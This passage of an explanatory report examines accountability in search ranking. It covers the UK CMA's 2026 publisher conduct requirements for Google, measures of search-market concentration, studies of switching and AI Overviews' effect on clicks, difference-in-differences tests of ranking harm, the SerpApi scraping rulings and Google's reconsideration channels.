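The corpus comes first because it is the easiest to check. The newspaper can search for the correction's exact headline and, if that fails, look in Search Console. If the correction is missing from the index, that suggests a fault in the corpus, which the newspaper may have caused.

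The investigator should next check how Google presents the anonymous page. Google offers a view that shows only web links. If the page is first in the normal results but eighth in that view, the layout has moved it up. The investigator should also read the page to the end, because it may close with a note that the police cleared the mechanic. If Google's preview text or AI Overview left that note out, the page itself is less misleading than the way Google presents it.

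If both pages appear in the plain list with the accusation on top, both were retrieved and the ranking put them in that order. The investigator still can't tell whether incoming links, past clicks or the wording of the page decided the order. Somebody may have stuffed the page with words that a reranker is known to favour, as the Glasgow researchers did with the Tylenol results.

An investigator may struggle to tell why a correction that Google has indexed doesn't appear in a search for the mechanic's name, however far down they scroll. Like the workshop's page at place 101, it may have failed at the first stage, or the reranker may have scored it too low. If adding a word from the correction's headline to the query brings it to the top, that suggests a mismatch in wording. But both stages use the query, so this test can't show which one failed.

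Telling them apart requires the list of candidates that the first stage fetched for the original query and the scores that each later step gave them. For an AI answer, it also requires the passages that went to the language model. Google may have kept those records, but the mechanic can't inspect them. Searching again next week won't recreate them, since the index and the ranking models will have changed.

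Opacity blocked accountability here because Google could blame the newspaper's headline, the newspaper could blame Google's ranking, and the mechanic couldn't refute either. The people in the Glasgow sessions had asked for corpus provenance, but that would have given them only part of what they needed in this case, since even a perfect record of where the anonymous page came from would not explain why it ranks first.

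### What the UK now requires Google to disclose

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to disclose some of the information publishers had lacked. The CMA had the power to do this because in October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set binding rules, called conduct requirements, for a powerful firm. This requirement covers publishers and generative AI, and most of it took effect on 3 December 2026.

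Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google has to do the following:

- give publishers effective controls to keep content that it collected for search out of the training and grounding of its AI, both within search and in products such as Gemini
- explain clearly how it uses that content and what the controls cover
- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features
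- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for users to reach it

Google must let publishers opt out of having their content used to ground AI answers in search, for sections of a site and, from March 2027, for single pages. It may not punish publishers in ordinary results for opting out. The rules cover AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based.

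The engagement figures should include impressions, clicks and click-through rate, separate from ordinary search. Google must also mark which visits to a site came from AI features, so publishers can judge for themselves what those visits are worth. This fills part of the gap in Search Console.

Google objected to much of this, and the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out Google's arguments and the regulator's replies. Google said page-level controls would mean constant recrawling. The CMA found no evidence for that, and Google later accepted that it could introduce the controls in nine months. Google also argued that the rules might expose how its AI works and restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals. The CMA replied that its concern was Google's position in search. It did let Google withhold commercial information if releasing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate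 interests, as long as Google informs the regulator.

On other points Google largely got what it wanted. It said that a draft attribution test, based on whether a source had made a "significant contribution" to an answer, could force it to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable pages. The CMA dropped the test because it was ambiguous and hard to apply. Google also said that figures on factual accuracy would reveal sensitive information to rivals and help people game its systems. The CMA dropped the requirement to provide them but kept a duty for Google to explain how it ensures and measures accuracy. Publishers wanted separate data for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google replied that users move between the two and that the numbers would be volatile. The CMA kept the data combined.

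Google still does not have to tell publishers how often its crawler visits for each purpose or which queries bring up their content in AI answers. Many publishers had asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see the purpose of each visit in their own logs. The CMA judged this no more effective than better controls and considerably more expensive. Google can also still get content that publishers have withheld from its AI through open-source datasets, because the CMA reasoned that these are available to anyone.

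The CMA also declined to require a complaints process for wrong attributions. It feared that Google would have to deal with a material fraction of the billions of sites in its index, and it thought publishers could withdraw an affected page. That would make matters worse for the newspaper, because withdrawing the correction from AI answers would leave the anonymous page as the main source on the mechanic. The CMA does expect Google to explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution, but this does not entitle them to a reply.

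The competition researchers Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argue that letting sites opt out of AI Overviews would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice, and many publishers may feel they can't risk disappearing from the top of the page. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that the regulator was ready to work on payment for content if the requirement doesn't secure a fair exchange.

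Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months in the first year, though only the regulator sees the detailed figures. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone who suffers loss because Google breaks the requirement can sue for damages or an injunction. The newspaper could do so if Google ignored its opt-out. The mechanic has no website, so the controls and the engagement figures don't apply, and the requirement doesn't oblige Google to explain why the accusation comes first.

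## Measuring dependence on a ranking provider

The last of the four questions about an infrastructural harm was whether the affected person can go elsewhere. For the mechanic, that depends on how many people look up the name on Google, how easily they would move to another engine, and whether that engine has its own index. An investigator can measure all three, although the most common measure of concentration misses an important kind of dependence.

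The most detailed recent figures come from the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the decision that gave Google this status in the UK. The investigation took nine months, and the CMA requested information from 80 market participants. It published many of the figures only as ranges to protect business secrets.

### Share of queries

Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, and Bing handles less than 5%. Google's share has stayed above 90% for seven years, and no rival has gained much market share for at least 15 years. Google is strongest on mobile devices, which account for 70% to 80% of UK searches.

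These figures depend on what counts as a query. Google's share in June 2025 dropped to between 70% and 80% when the CMA added every request that people typed into AI assistants, but it stayed above 90% when the CMA added only the requests that an assistant answered using a web search. The CMA gave more weight to the narrower count, because people use assistants for many things they would never have used a search engine for.

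The narrow count leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from its training and that people might otherwise have typed into Google, such as how to patch a tyre. The wide count is too high because it includes requests that don't replace a Google search, such as rewriting a cover letter. A fair figure lies somewhere in between, and it was changing quickly when the data ended. ChatGPT received less than 5% as many queries as Google Search in December 2024, and 10% to 15% as many six months later.

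A provider's share of queries also doesn't measure how much it can steer its users. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measures this "performative power" directly, through experiments on how the order of results changes what people click. On Google and Bing, position affected clicks more for queries with many candidate results. "Bicycle repair shops" is probably such a query, so the workshop may depend on the ranking more than a shop with an unusual speciality would.

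### Who controls the defaults

A default search engine is the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Google is the default on Apple devices and in its own browser, Chrome. In 2024 it paid between £3 billion and £4 billion for default positions in the UK, or 30% to 40% of its UK search revenue. Most of the money went to Apple, whose mobile devices account for 30% to 40% of UK queries.

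Rivals struggle to match these payments. According to a Google analysis that came out in the US monopoly case, Microsoft would have to give Apple 122% of Bing's revenue to equal what Google pays, so Bing would lose money on every search.

The share of queries that arrive through a default is a useful indicator, and for Google it has been more than half in every month since March 2022. But it overstates the power of defaults if many people using the default would have chosen Google anyway. Google says they would, citing its popularity on Windows computers, where Bing is the default. In the UK, owners of new Android phones are asked to choose a search engine, and a large majority choose Google, which supports its claim. However, people who stay with Microsoft's Edge browser do 80% of their searches on Bing.

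### Why people stay with Google

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment designed to find out how much of Google's share comes from preference and how much from inertia. The participants were Americans who search on desktop or laptop computers. The paper first came out in January 2025, and the 2026 revision changed some of its headline figures.

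The researchers recruited participants in spring 2024 through Prolific, an online survey panel. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the results cover 1,461 of them, after the researchers had removed people who searched very little, used their browser inconsistently or dropped out. About 96% were Google users, whom the researchers divided at random:

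- 52 people formed a control group.
- 149 had to choose a search engine and got step-by-step help to make it their default.
- 136 were offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back.
- 1,059 were offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose an engine.

Having to choose made almost no difference, as only 1.2% of the Google users in that group picked Bing. The two-day switch had a much more lasting effect. Among those who went through with it, Bing still had 46% of searches two months later. When the researchers asked people in this group why they were still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

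Of the people who switched to Bing for two weeks in return for payment, 33% kept it when the payment ended and they had to choose again. Hardly any of the 149 people in the second group picked Bing when given the same choice, and the main difference was that the people who switched had now used it. Defaults therefore seem to protect Google mostly by keeping people from trying a rival.

People may have stayed with Bing after the trial because they learned more about it or because they formed a habit. In the exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). When Allcott and colleagues reran their model assuming that habit explained everything, the predicted market shares hardly changed.

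In that model, changing the setting costs users less than a cent per fortnight, but an estimated 34% never reconsider their default. If everybody paid attention, knew how good both engines were and could switch for free, Bing's share of US desktop search would rise from 11% to 24%. Google's share would fall by about 13 points, but most people would still use it.

#### Result quality and data

Some people in the trial saw Bing's results in reverse order on each page, without knowing it. They rated Bing lower and clicked the top link much less often, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true drop could also be as large as nine points. The CMA cites a 2020 Google study, also from the US case, which found that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. If searchers stay when the ranking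 gets worse, the company has less commercial reason to restore a publisher's wrongly demoted page.

Allcott and colleagues also tested the claim that Google stays ahead because it has more data on what people search for and click. They took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and tracked how often people clicked the top result as Bing gathered more searches for each term. The click rate rose, but by less with each additional search. With all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. This is one reason they doubt that data sharing alone would shift the market.

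The CMA gives data a bigger role. It notes that Google uses data about its users to decide which pages to crawl and index, and that Google pays to store some of it for up to 18 months. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Bing estimate covers only what clicks add to the ranking of results for a given term. It leaves out any advantage in finding pages, which could be what matters for the workshop whose page no crawler has fetched.

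#### Criticisms of the experiment

The experiment's biggest gap is that it left out phones, which account for most UK searches, because parts of it wouldn't work on them. Allcott and colleagues accept that switching may be harder on phones. The CMA's interviews give some support for this. Most people knew they could change the default engine on their device, but only a handful could do it readily. Google objected that the question was confusing because a device can have several search boxes. The CMA thought a misunderstanding very unlikely, since participants had already spent about 50 minutes on search tasks.

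The sample is younger, better educated and better paid than US adults as a whole, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change engines for $10. The researchers reweighted the results by age, income and education and came to much the same conclusions, but reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure.

The data estimate is weaker, and the researchers call it speculative. It comes only from new search terms, and they had to extrapolate to popular ones.

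Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google. The researchers registered their plan for the main experimental results before collecting any data, which limits how much these ties could have shaped those results.

### The strategic market status finding

A firm qualifies for strategic market status in the UK if it has "substantial and entrenched" market power in a digital activity and a position of "strategic significance". The CMA based its finding about Google on query shares, defaults and barriers such as the cost of building an index. To assess strategic significance, it also counted the businesses that rely on Google, including more than 200,000 that advertise on its search engine in the UK.

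Google argued that the test should be at least as strict as the "dominance" test in ordinary competition law. The CMA replied that Parliament had written a different test. Google also said that the regulator had presumed Google's power would last and left the company to disprove it. The CMA denied this, but its guidance says that a lack of "clear and convincing evidence" of coming change will generally support a finding of entrenched power. Google's complaint has some merit, although 15 years without a growing rival would be good evidence of entrenched power under almost any test.

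The prediction about AI is less certain. The CMA had to look at least five years ahead, and it found nothing in Google's internal documents to suggest that Google expected assistants to substantially disrupt its position in that time. The documents about competitors only went up to January 2025, before much of ChatGPT's growth in the UK. The designation lasts five years, but the CMA can revoke it sooner.

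The decision does not find or assume that Google did anything wrong. Someone in the mechanic's position could cite it to show that people in the UK have few alternatives to Google, but would need other evidence that Google handled the page badly.

### Counting indexes as well as brands

Query shares describe brands, and several brands can depend on one index. Take an invented market with five search engines:

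| Brand | Share of queries | Source of results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Its own index |
| B | 4% | Second index |
| C | 3% | Second index |
| D | 1% | Second index |
| E | 2% | Its own index |

Three of the four apparent alternatives to A (B, C and D) buy their results from the same supplier, so 8 of the remaining 10 points, or 80%, depend on that supplier.

The standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), barely reflects dependence on a ranking provider. It is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

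By brand: 90² + 4² + 3² + 1² + 2² = 8,130

By index: 90² + 8² + 2² = 8,168

The difference is 38 points, or less than half a percent, because the squared 90% share makes up nearly all of the total. An investigator can avoid this problem by leaving out the dominant engine and calculating the HHI for the remaining 10%. The four brands then have shares of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, which give an HHI of 3,000. The two indexes have shares of 80% and 20%, which give an HHI of 6,800.

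The shared supplier matters to anyone with a complaint. If the second index drops the workshop's page, the page disappears from B, C and D. If the false page about the mechanic ranks first in that index, someone who checks the story on all three engines may see it three times and take this as confirmation.

Brands that share an index can still show different results if they add sources or reorder the results they buy. An investigator should therefore ask who controls the ranking as well as who owns the index. At least one company told the CMA that Microsoft decides the ranking of that company's results.

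The real UK market is much like the invented one. Bing is the only other English-language engine that maintains search infrastructure at scale, and DuckDuckGo and Yahoo buy results from it. Brave and Mojeek run their own indexes but have very few users. Bing and the brands it supplies together receive less than 10% of queries.

### A publisher's share of traffic

National figures don't show how much a single publisher depends on Google. For publishers in general, the CMA says only that Google's News tab, Top Stories and Discover feed together account for the "vast majority" of referral traffic. It doesn't give a number or make clear whether this means all referrals or just those from Google.

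A publisher can measure its dependence better with its own visitor statistics. Suppose the bicycle workshop's site gets 1,000 visits a month, of which 600 come from Google, 50 from other search engines, 100 from links elsewhere and 250 from people who type the address. Google supplies 60% of all visits and 92% of visits from search. Both figures are correct, so the owner should state which total a percentage refers to.

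Visits don't measure trade either. People who type in the web address may be regulars who spend the most, or they may have first found the workshop through Google a year ago. Asking new customers how they heard about the workshop would give the owner a better idea of what a fall in the ranking would cost.

### When Microsoft withdrew its search service

A publisher gains little from a rival engine that few people use, but companies that buy search results can switch suppliers, at a cost. In 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' software query Bing and get results back. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced the closure on 12 May, leaving customers three months to find a replacement, and that the alternatives cost 40% to 483% more.

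The service had let small companies offer web search without building an index. Techzine's *Microsoft pulls the plug on Bing Search APIs* reports that it had already become less attractive because Microsoft raised its prices sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026* (the headline gives the wrong year) puts some of the increases at up to ten times the old price.

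After the closure, large customers such as DuckDuckGo kept long-term access while small developers lost theirs, according to heise online's *Now AI agents are coming*, which cites insiders quoted by Wired. A customer's bargaining power may therefore matter as much as the number of suppliers.

Microsoft pointed customers to "Grounding with Bing Search", a service that feeds web information to AI models. ITC.ua's *Microsoft shuts down Bing Search API* notes that the service doesn't provide raw results, so a developer can't use it to build a full search engine. The old service let a small company reorder Bing's results and design its own page, but Microsoft keeps more of the search pipeline to itself with the new one.

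Most of the press coverage dates from the announcement, so it is better evidence of what developers feared than of what happened to them. Later accounts are patchy. The newsletter writer msukhareva reports that the search engines Ecosia and Qwant, which had relied heavily on Bing, are now building a European index called Staan, with results that are "not fantastic". msukhareva also reports that OpenAI's search went down for a day, which would be a striking example of dependence, but this is a single commentator's claim.

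The episode suggests that a company buying its search results could measure its dependence by how much notice the supplier must give, what the cheapest adequate substitute costs, and which steps of the pipeline the company would still control after switching.

### Who supplies search to AI assistants

AI assistants also need search results, and some of the companies that sell them depend on other providers. Tavily provides search for AI agents but does not own the underlying index, according to Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, so it has to find another source whenever a big supplier withdraws. Ecosia uses Exa, a newer supplier aimed at AI developers, for AI overviews on 30% to 40% of queries, according to Sacra's *Supply Gap for Custom Search Alternatives*. Sacra writes for investors, so its figures need checking against the companies' own records.

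The supply arrangements reported in 2025 looked like this:

| Service | Where its search results came from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own search infrastructure and that of others | CMA |
| Gemini | Google Search, among other inputs | CMA |
| Perplexity | Its own infrastructure | CMA |
| Perplexity | Brave's API | ITC.ua |
| Mistral | Brave's API | ITC.ua |

The two accounts of Perplexity conflict. Perplexity told the CMA that it relies solely on its own infrastructure. It said this in reply to a formal request for information, so the statement is stronger evidence than a line in a news story. The disagreement shows how hard it is for an outsider to find out which index an assistant uses.

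AI assistants have made search indexes slightly less concentrated. OpenAI and Perplexity have built search infrastructure, and Brave and Exa have new customers. If these indexes last, a page missing from one will have a better chance of appearing in another.

Concentration has eased much more slowly in the part of the market that users see. In the CMA's survey, 77% of people who used AI assistants used ChatGPT, and no other assistant was used by much more than a quarter. Google showed its AI Overviews on more UK queries than ChatGPT received in total, and it could do this without users having to change their habits.

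Google can also promote its assistant in the same ways it promoted its search engine. It pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum and a share of advertising revenue to preinstall Gemini, and it has built Gemini into Chrome. When the CMA reported, people could make ChatGPT or Perplexity their default engine in Chrome only by installing an extension, and neither appeared on the Android choice screen. In September 2025, a month before the CMA's decision, a US court barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for Search and Gemini. The ban may weaken this advantage, but it had not taken effect when the CMA reported.

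By mid-2025, assistants had added some new indexes and one very large new intermediary, and Google remained strong in both search and the AI answers attached to it. For the mechanic, this means the false accusation can appear in more places. A correction in Google's index may fix Google's results and Gemini's answers, but ChatGPT may still be using another company's copy.

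## Testing whether a ranking decision caused the harm

Suppose a website that compares repair shops used to get 10,000 clicks a day from Google and now gets 4,000. Its owner blames a ranking update. The update may be the cause, but a seasonal drop in demand, a server fault or an AI Overview above the links could also have reduced the clicks. A regulator or court will ask about each possibility.

### Checks the owner can make alone

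Google announces its larger ranking updates and publishes their start and finish dates. An update can take weeks to roll out, so the owner should compare a full week before it started with a full week after it finished. If the clicks began to fall ten days before the update, the update didn't start the fall. A matching date is weaker evidence that the update caused the fall, because Google also makes many changes it doesn't announce.

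The owner should then find out whether the site lost positions or only clicks. For each query, Search Console gives the site's average position, its clicks and its impressions, which are the times it appeared in the results. Clicks equal impressions multiplied by the click-through rate. If the site had 200,000 impressions a day and 5% led to a click, that made 10,000 clicks. The figure of 4,000 could now come about in two ways:

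| | Impressions | Click-through rate | Average position | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200,000 | 5% | 3 | 10,000 |
| After, if the site lost positions | 100,000 | 4% | 8 | 4,000 |
| After, if it lost only clicks | 200,000 | 2% | 3 | 4,000 |

In the last row Google still ranks the site third, so the owner should look at what else is on the results page. The average position can mislead, though, because it improves when a site disappears from the queries where it ranked worst. It's safer to compare the same queries before and after.

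Search Console also lists indexing errors and any manual action against the site. The owner should check for a stray "noindex" tag, a new robots.txt rule and a redesign that changed the pages' addresses. If visits from email and from links on other sites fell on the same day, a problem with the site more likely caused the drop than a ranking decision.

### A difference-in-differences example

Even a site with no faults and a well-timed fall may only have shared in a general decline. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, in which the median publisher's traffic from Google fell by 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. To allow for such trends, the owner needs similar sites that the update did not demote. The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts their change from the site's own:

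| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's site | 10,000 | 4,000 | −6,000 |
| Matched sites (average) | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 |
| Difference | | | −4,000 |

If the site's traffic had followed the same trend as the other sites', it would have kept 8,000 clicks. That leaves 4,000 of the 6,000 lost clicks to explain, and the owner shouldn't blame the ranking decision for the other 2,000.

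Subtracting the matched sites' loss works here because both started at 10,000 clicks. If the matched sites had gone from 1,000 clicks to 800, subtracting 200 would leave 5,800 clicks to explain, which is too many. Comparing proportions solves this. The matched sites kept 80% of their clicks, so the owner's site should have kept 8,000, and the loss left to explain is again 4,000.

The method assumes that the owner's site and the matched sites would have moved in parallel without the update, that nothing else affected only the owner's site at the same time, and that the update didn't affect the matched sites.

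Seasonal changes in demand can violate the first assumption. Demand for bicycle repairs drops in winter, so comparing the site with matched sites that cover car repairs would make an ordinary seasonal fall look like a penalty. The owner can check for this by doing the same calculation for the same weeks of the previous year.

The last assumption is doubtful in search, because when one site drops, others move up. Suppose 500 of the matched sites' 8,000 clicks came from searchers who would otherwise have chosen the owner's site. Without the update, the matched sites would have had 7,500 clicks, so the unexplained loss shrinks to 3,500. If the update also demoted some of the matched sites, the comparison understates the loss it caused. An owner who picks the matched sites after seeing the results can get almost any answer, so they should be chosen using data from before the owner's traffic fell.

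Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this method on Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of US search in May 2024 but had not yet done so in Germany or France. The paper compares monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French.

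A placebo test that used March 2024 as a false launch date found no significant effect, as expected. Another check was less reassuring. The result holds if the languages drifted apart after May by up to 40% (German) or 35% (French) of the largest shift seen before the launch, so a drift as large as that earlier shift could hide the effect.

The choice of comparison group mattered even more. Measured against Japanese articles, the English ones lost 16.53%, about three times as much. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience differs more and the comparison had to stop before Google launched AI Overviews in Japan in August 2024. A site owner who uses only one set of matched sites can't see how much the estimate depends on that choice, and should try at least two.

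### How many clicks AI answers take

The owner's site may have lost some of its 4,000 clicks to AI Overviews without losing any positions. Researchers can estimate this effect by combining people's browsing records with results pages that software collects automatically. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) did this for a panel's Google searches. About 18% of the results pages had an AI Overview. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to those pages and a source cited in the overview in just 1%. On pages without an overview, they clicked a search result in 15% of visits.

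The researchers make no causal claim. Google may show overviews mostly for questions people would have settled without a click. They also collected the pages on 10 and 11 April 2025, so some may have differed from what the panel saw.

An experiment can remove the first of these doubts. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. It left Google unchanged for 396 people chosen at random and hid every AI Overview from another 374, moving the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of the people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, but so many dropped out or avoided it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

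Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who could see the overview made 0.38 clicks on outside websites per search, and people whose extension hid it made 0.61. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%. In the same searches, 72% ended without a click to an outside site when the overview was visible, and 54% when it was hidden. Where Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the extension had no other effect. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

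Data from the group that never saw an overview also helps interpret the panel study. These people averaged 0.61 clicks per search when an overview would have appeared and 0.66 otherwise. The questions that trigger overviews were thus only slightly less likely to lead to a click, so the overviews may well have caused most of the gap in the panel data.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32. Lower down, an overview made no difference (0.69 against 0.68). But Google chooses where to put each overview, so the kinds of question may also differ between the two positions. In a summary for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. They also found that people who clicked through stayed no longer on the sites they reached, although Google had said that overviews send publishers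 better visitors.

The participants were paid, used desktop computers and took part for two weeks, so the experiment can't show what happens on phones or whether habits change over a year. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 people, and the smaller sample makes their finding of no change in ad clicks less certain.

The 38% loss and the 5% loss on Wikipedia measure different things, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and only some US searches show an overview. Multiplying 40% by the 42% of searches in the experiment that showed an overview, and then by the 38% loss, gives 6.4%. Using the panel's 18% instead of 42% gives 2.7%. The Wikipedia estimates fall between these two figures.

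The owner can use the same arithmetic. Suppose AI Overviews began to appear above searches that would have brought half of the expected 8,000 clicks, but not above any of the matched sites' searches. A 38% loss on 4,000 clicks is 1,520, which leaves about 2,500 lost clicks to attribute to the ranking update. This estimate is rough because the 38% is an average across all websites and may not fit one that compares repair shops, but it's better than attributing the whole loss to the update.

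### Testing the ranking from outside

The mechanic has no website and therefore no click data. Someone else can still run scripted queries, meaning a fixed list of searches repeated from set places and devices, and save the results. Searching for the mechanic's name every week from three towns would show whether the false page stays first and whether it appears for people searching locally. The site owner could run 50 queries the same way to get a record of positions that doesn't depend on Search Console.

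The weak point of an audit that uses scripted queries is the list of queries. As Agarwal and Sen point out, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found AI Overviews on 67% of searches with a curated set of queries, compared with 42% of the searches that the experiment's participants typed themselves. Scripted queries show what the engine returns for those queries, but not how many people type them or what they click. An auditor should therefore publish the list and explain how the queries were chosen.

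Paired test pages come closest to isolating a cause. The auditor makes two pages that are identical except for one feature and checks whether the engine ranks them differently. In an audit described by Rezk and colleagues, Wilson and Caliskan ranked identical CVs against a job description, changing only the names to suggest different genders and ethnic groups. If CVs with one group of names consistently rank lower, the names must be the reason. The Tylenol task in Glasgow in 2025 worked on the same principle, since the only change that raised the biography's ranking was a few added words.

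Both tests used rankers outside a live web search engine. On the open web, Google may treat two nearly identical pages as duplicates and show only one, and new pages lack the incoming links and past clicks that helped or hurt the original. A publisher can instead change one feature on a randomly chosen half of its existing pages. This can show whether the feature affects ranking, but not whether it caused an earlier fall.

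### When the page never reached the reranker

All these designs examine the final results, but the decisive step may come earlier. Jaenich and colleagues found that a group's exposure depends more on how many of its documents enter the ranking than on their order. They worked out every possible arrangement for rankings of 100 places. Once the number of documents from a group was fixed, its total exposure could vary only within a narrow range, which shrank further as the number grew. Jänich (2025) extends this work in the doctoral thesis *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results* and concludes that adding or removing documents changes a group's exposure more effectively than reranking alone.

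The finding has limits. A few extra documents near the bottom add little exposure, and Jaenich and colleagues saw large shifts only when a group gained about five or more. The finding also depends on the exposure formula, which gives the first ten places in a ranking of 100 only about 22% of the total exposure. Real searchers pay far less attention to page seven than that formula assumes. For a site with only one candidate page, moving from 40th to second is worth much more than entering the candidate set. Under any formula, though, a page outside the candidate set gets no exposure from the reranker.

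Outside auditors should record how many of a group's pages appear at any depth in the results, across many wordings of a query, as well as their positions. An audit that only compares the order of visible pages will miss those that dropped out. Asking the company to make its reranker fairer won't bring back a site's missing pages.

An insider can test whether the reranker caused a page to go missing by adding the page to the candidate set by hand and seeing where the reranker places it. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) separates retrieval from reranking in a similar way. One of its experiments included every relevant document among the candidates, so any mistake had to come from the ranking. In the other, the first stage had to find candidates among 5,183 documents, so a relevant one could also be lost before reranking.

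Jaenich and colleagues also built a tool that predicts each group's exposure before a search runs, using only how often the query's words occur in each group's documents. On two collections of Wikipedia articles, its predictions were up to 40% more accurate than those of the next best method. But the tool needs word counts from the whole index, which Google doesn't publish.

### Getting the data

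The EU's Digital Services Act offers one way to get this kind of data. As Rezk and colleagues note, the Act treats search and ranking systems as possible sources of systemic risk to public debate. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines, including Google Search and Bing, to study such risks in the EU. They have been able to do so since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. The Act also requires these companies to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their services.

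Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, so the site owner can't use Article 40 to collect evidence for a private dispute. A university team could ask for candidate lists and ranking scores to study how updates treat small publishers, but it would have to tie the question to a systemic risk, and lost bicycle customers don't easily fit that category. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

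Most auditors will keep scraping results pages or buying scraped results from companies such as SerpApi. SerpApi has about 42 staff and disguises its automated Google searches as those of ordinary users, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). It sells the results to customers including Nvidia and Perplexity. Google sued SerpApi under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

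Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's DMCA claims against SerpApi on 20 July 2026. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system acted with the authority of those who own the copyright in the results. Getting past a system that keeps scrapers away from public results is not enough on its own to support such a claim, according to Southern's (2026) *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*.

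In August Google filed a narrower complaint that dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps and relied instead on the terms of content licences (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). The judge dismissed it on 9 November and gave Google 21 days to amend it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). That period ended on 30 November. Novaknown describes the July dismissal as final for ordinary search results, so any new complaint would have to rest on something narrower.

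The rulings help auditors who scrape, but they come from one US trial court and concern one statute. They don't decide whether scraping breaks Google's terms of service or another country's law, and Google can still block scrapers by technical means. An auditor who depends on a supplier like SerpApi should save the raw pages as well as the figures drawn from them, because it may not be possible to collect the pages again.

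## Asking a search company to reverse a decision

If the owner of the comparison site runs these checks and concludes that a ranking update reduced the site's traffic by about 2,500 clicks a day, the easiest next step is to ask Google to restore its ranking. Whether anyone at Google has to consider the request depends mainly on whether an employee or a program demoted the site.

### Google's own channels

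When Google's staff impose a manual action on a site for breaking a spam policy, the owner can fix the problem and send a reconsideration request through Search Console. A separate process covers SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which included draft ranking rules for Google, describes these as the two main ways for businesses to raise concerns about how they are treated in the results.

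Searchers have fewer options. According to Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), people can report spam or a SafeSearch problem at any time. Google also looks for unintended effects of its updates by asking human raters, withholding an update from some users as a comparison, and monitoring social media. These methods may alert Google to a problem, but people who complain don't get a decision. The mechanic could report the anonymous page as spam, but a page can contain false information without breaking a spam policy.

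Google can reconsider a manual action because it is a decision about one site. An employee found that the site broke a written policy, so another employee can check whether it still does and lift the penalty if it doesn't. A ranking update changes how Google scores every page, and the comparison site falls because other pages now score higher. To restore its position, Google would have to make an exception for it or change the scoring for everyone.

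Google argues that publishers will naturally drop from, say, second place to sixth in any ranking. That is a good reason not to hear an appeal about every lost place, but a weaker reason for refusing appeals when software enforces a spam policy. Software can wrongly label an honest shop as spam, just as an employee can, and Google accepted that such misclassifications happen when it suggested that the CMA focus on them. Yet Google's reconsideration process covers only mistakes made by employees.

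Even site owners who receive a manual action cannot fully appeal it. The CMA found that a reconsideration request lets publishers tell Google they have changed their sites to comply, but not argue that Google misapplied the policy.

### Seven requests about one policy

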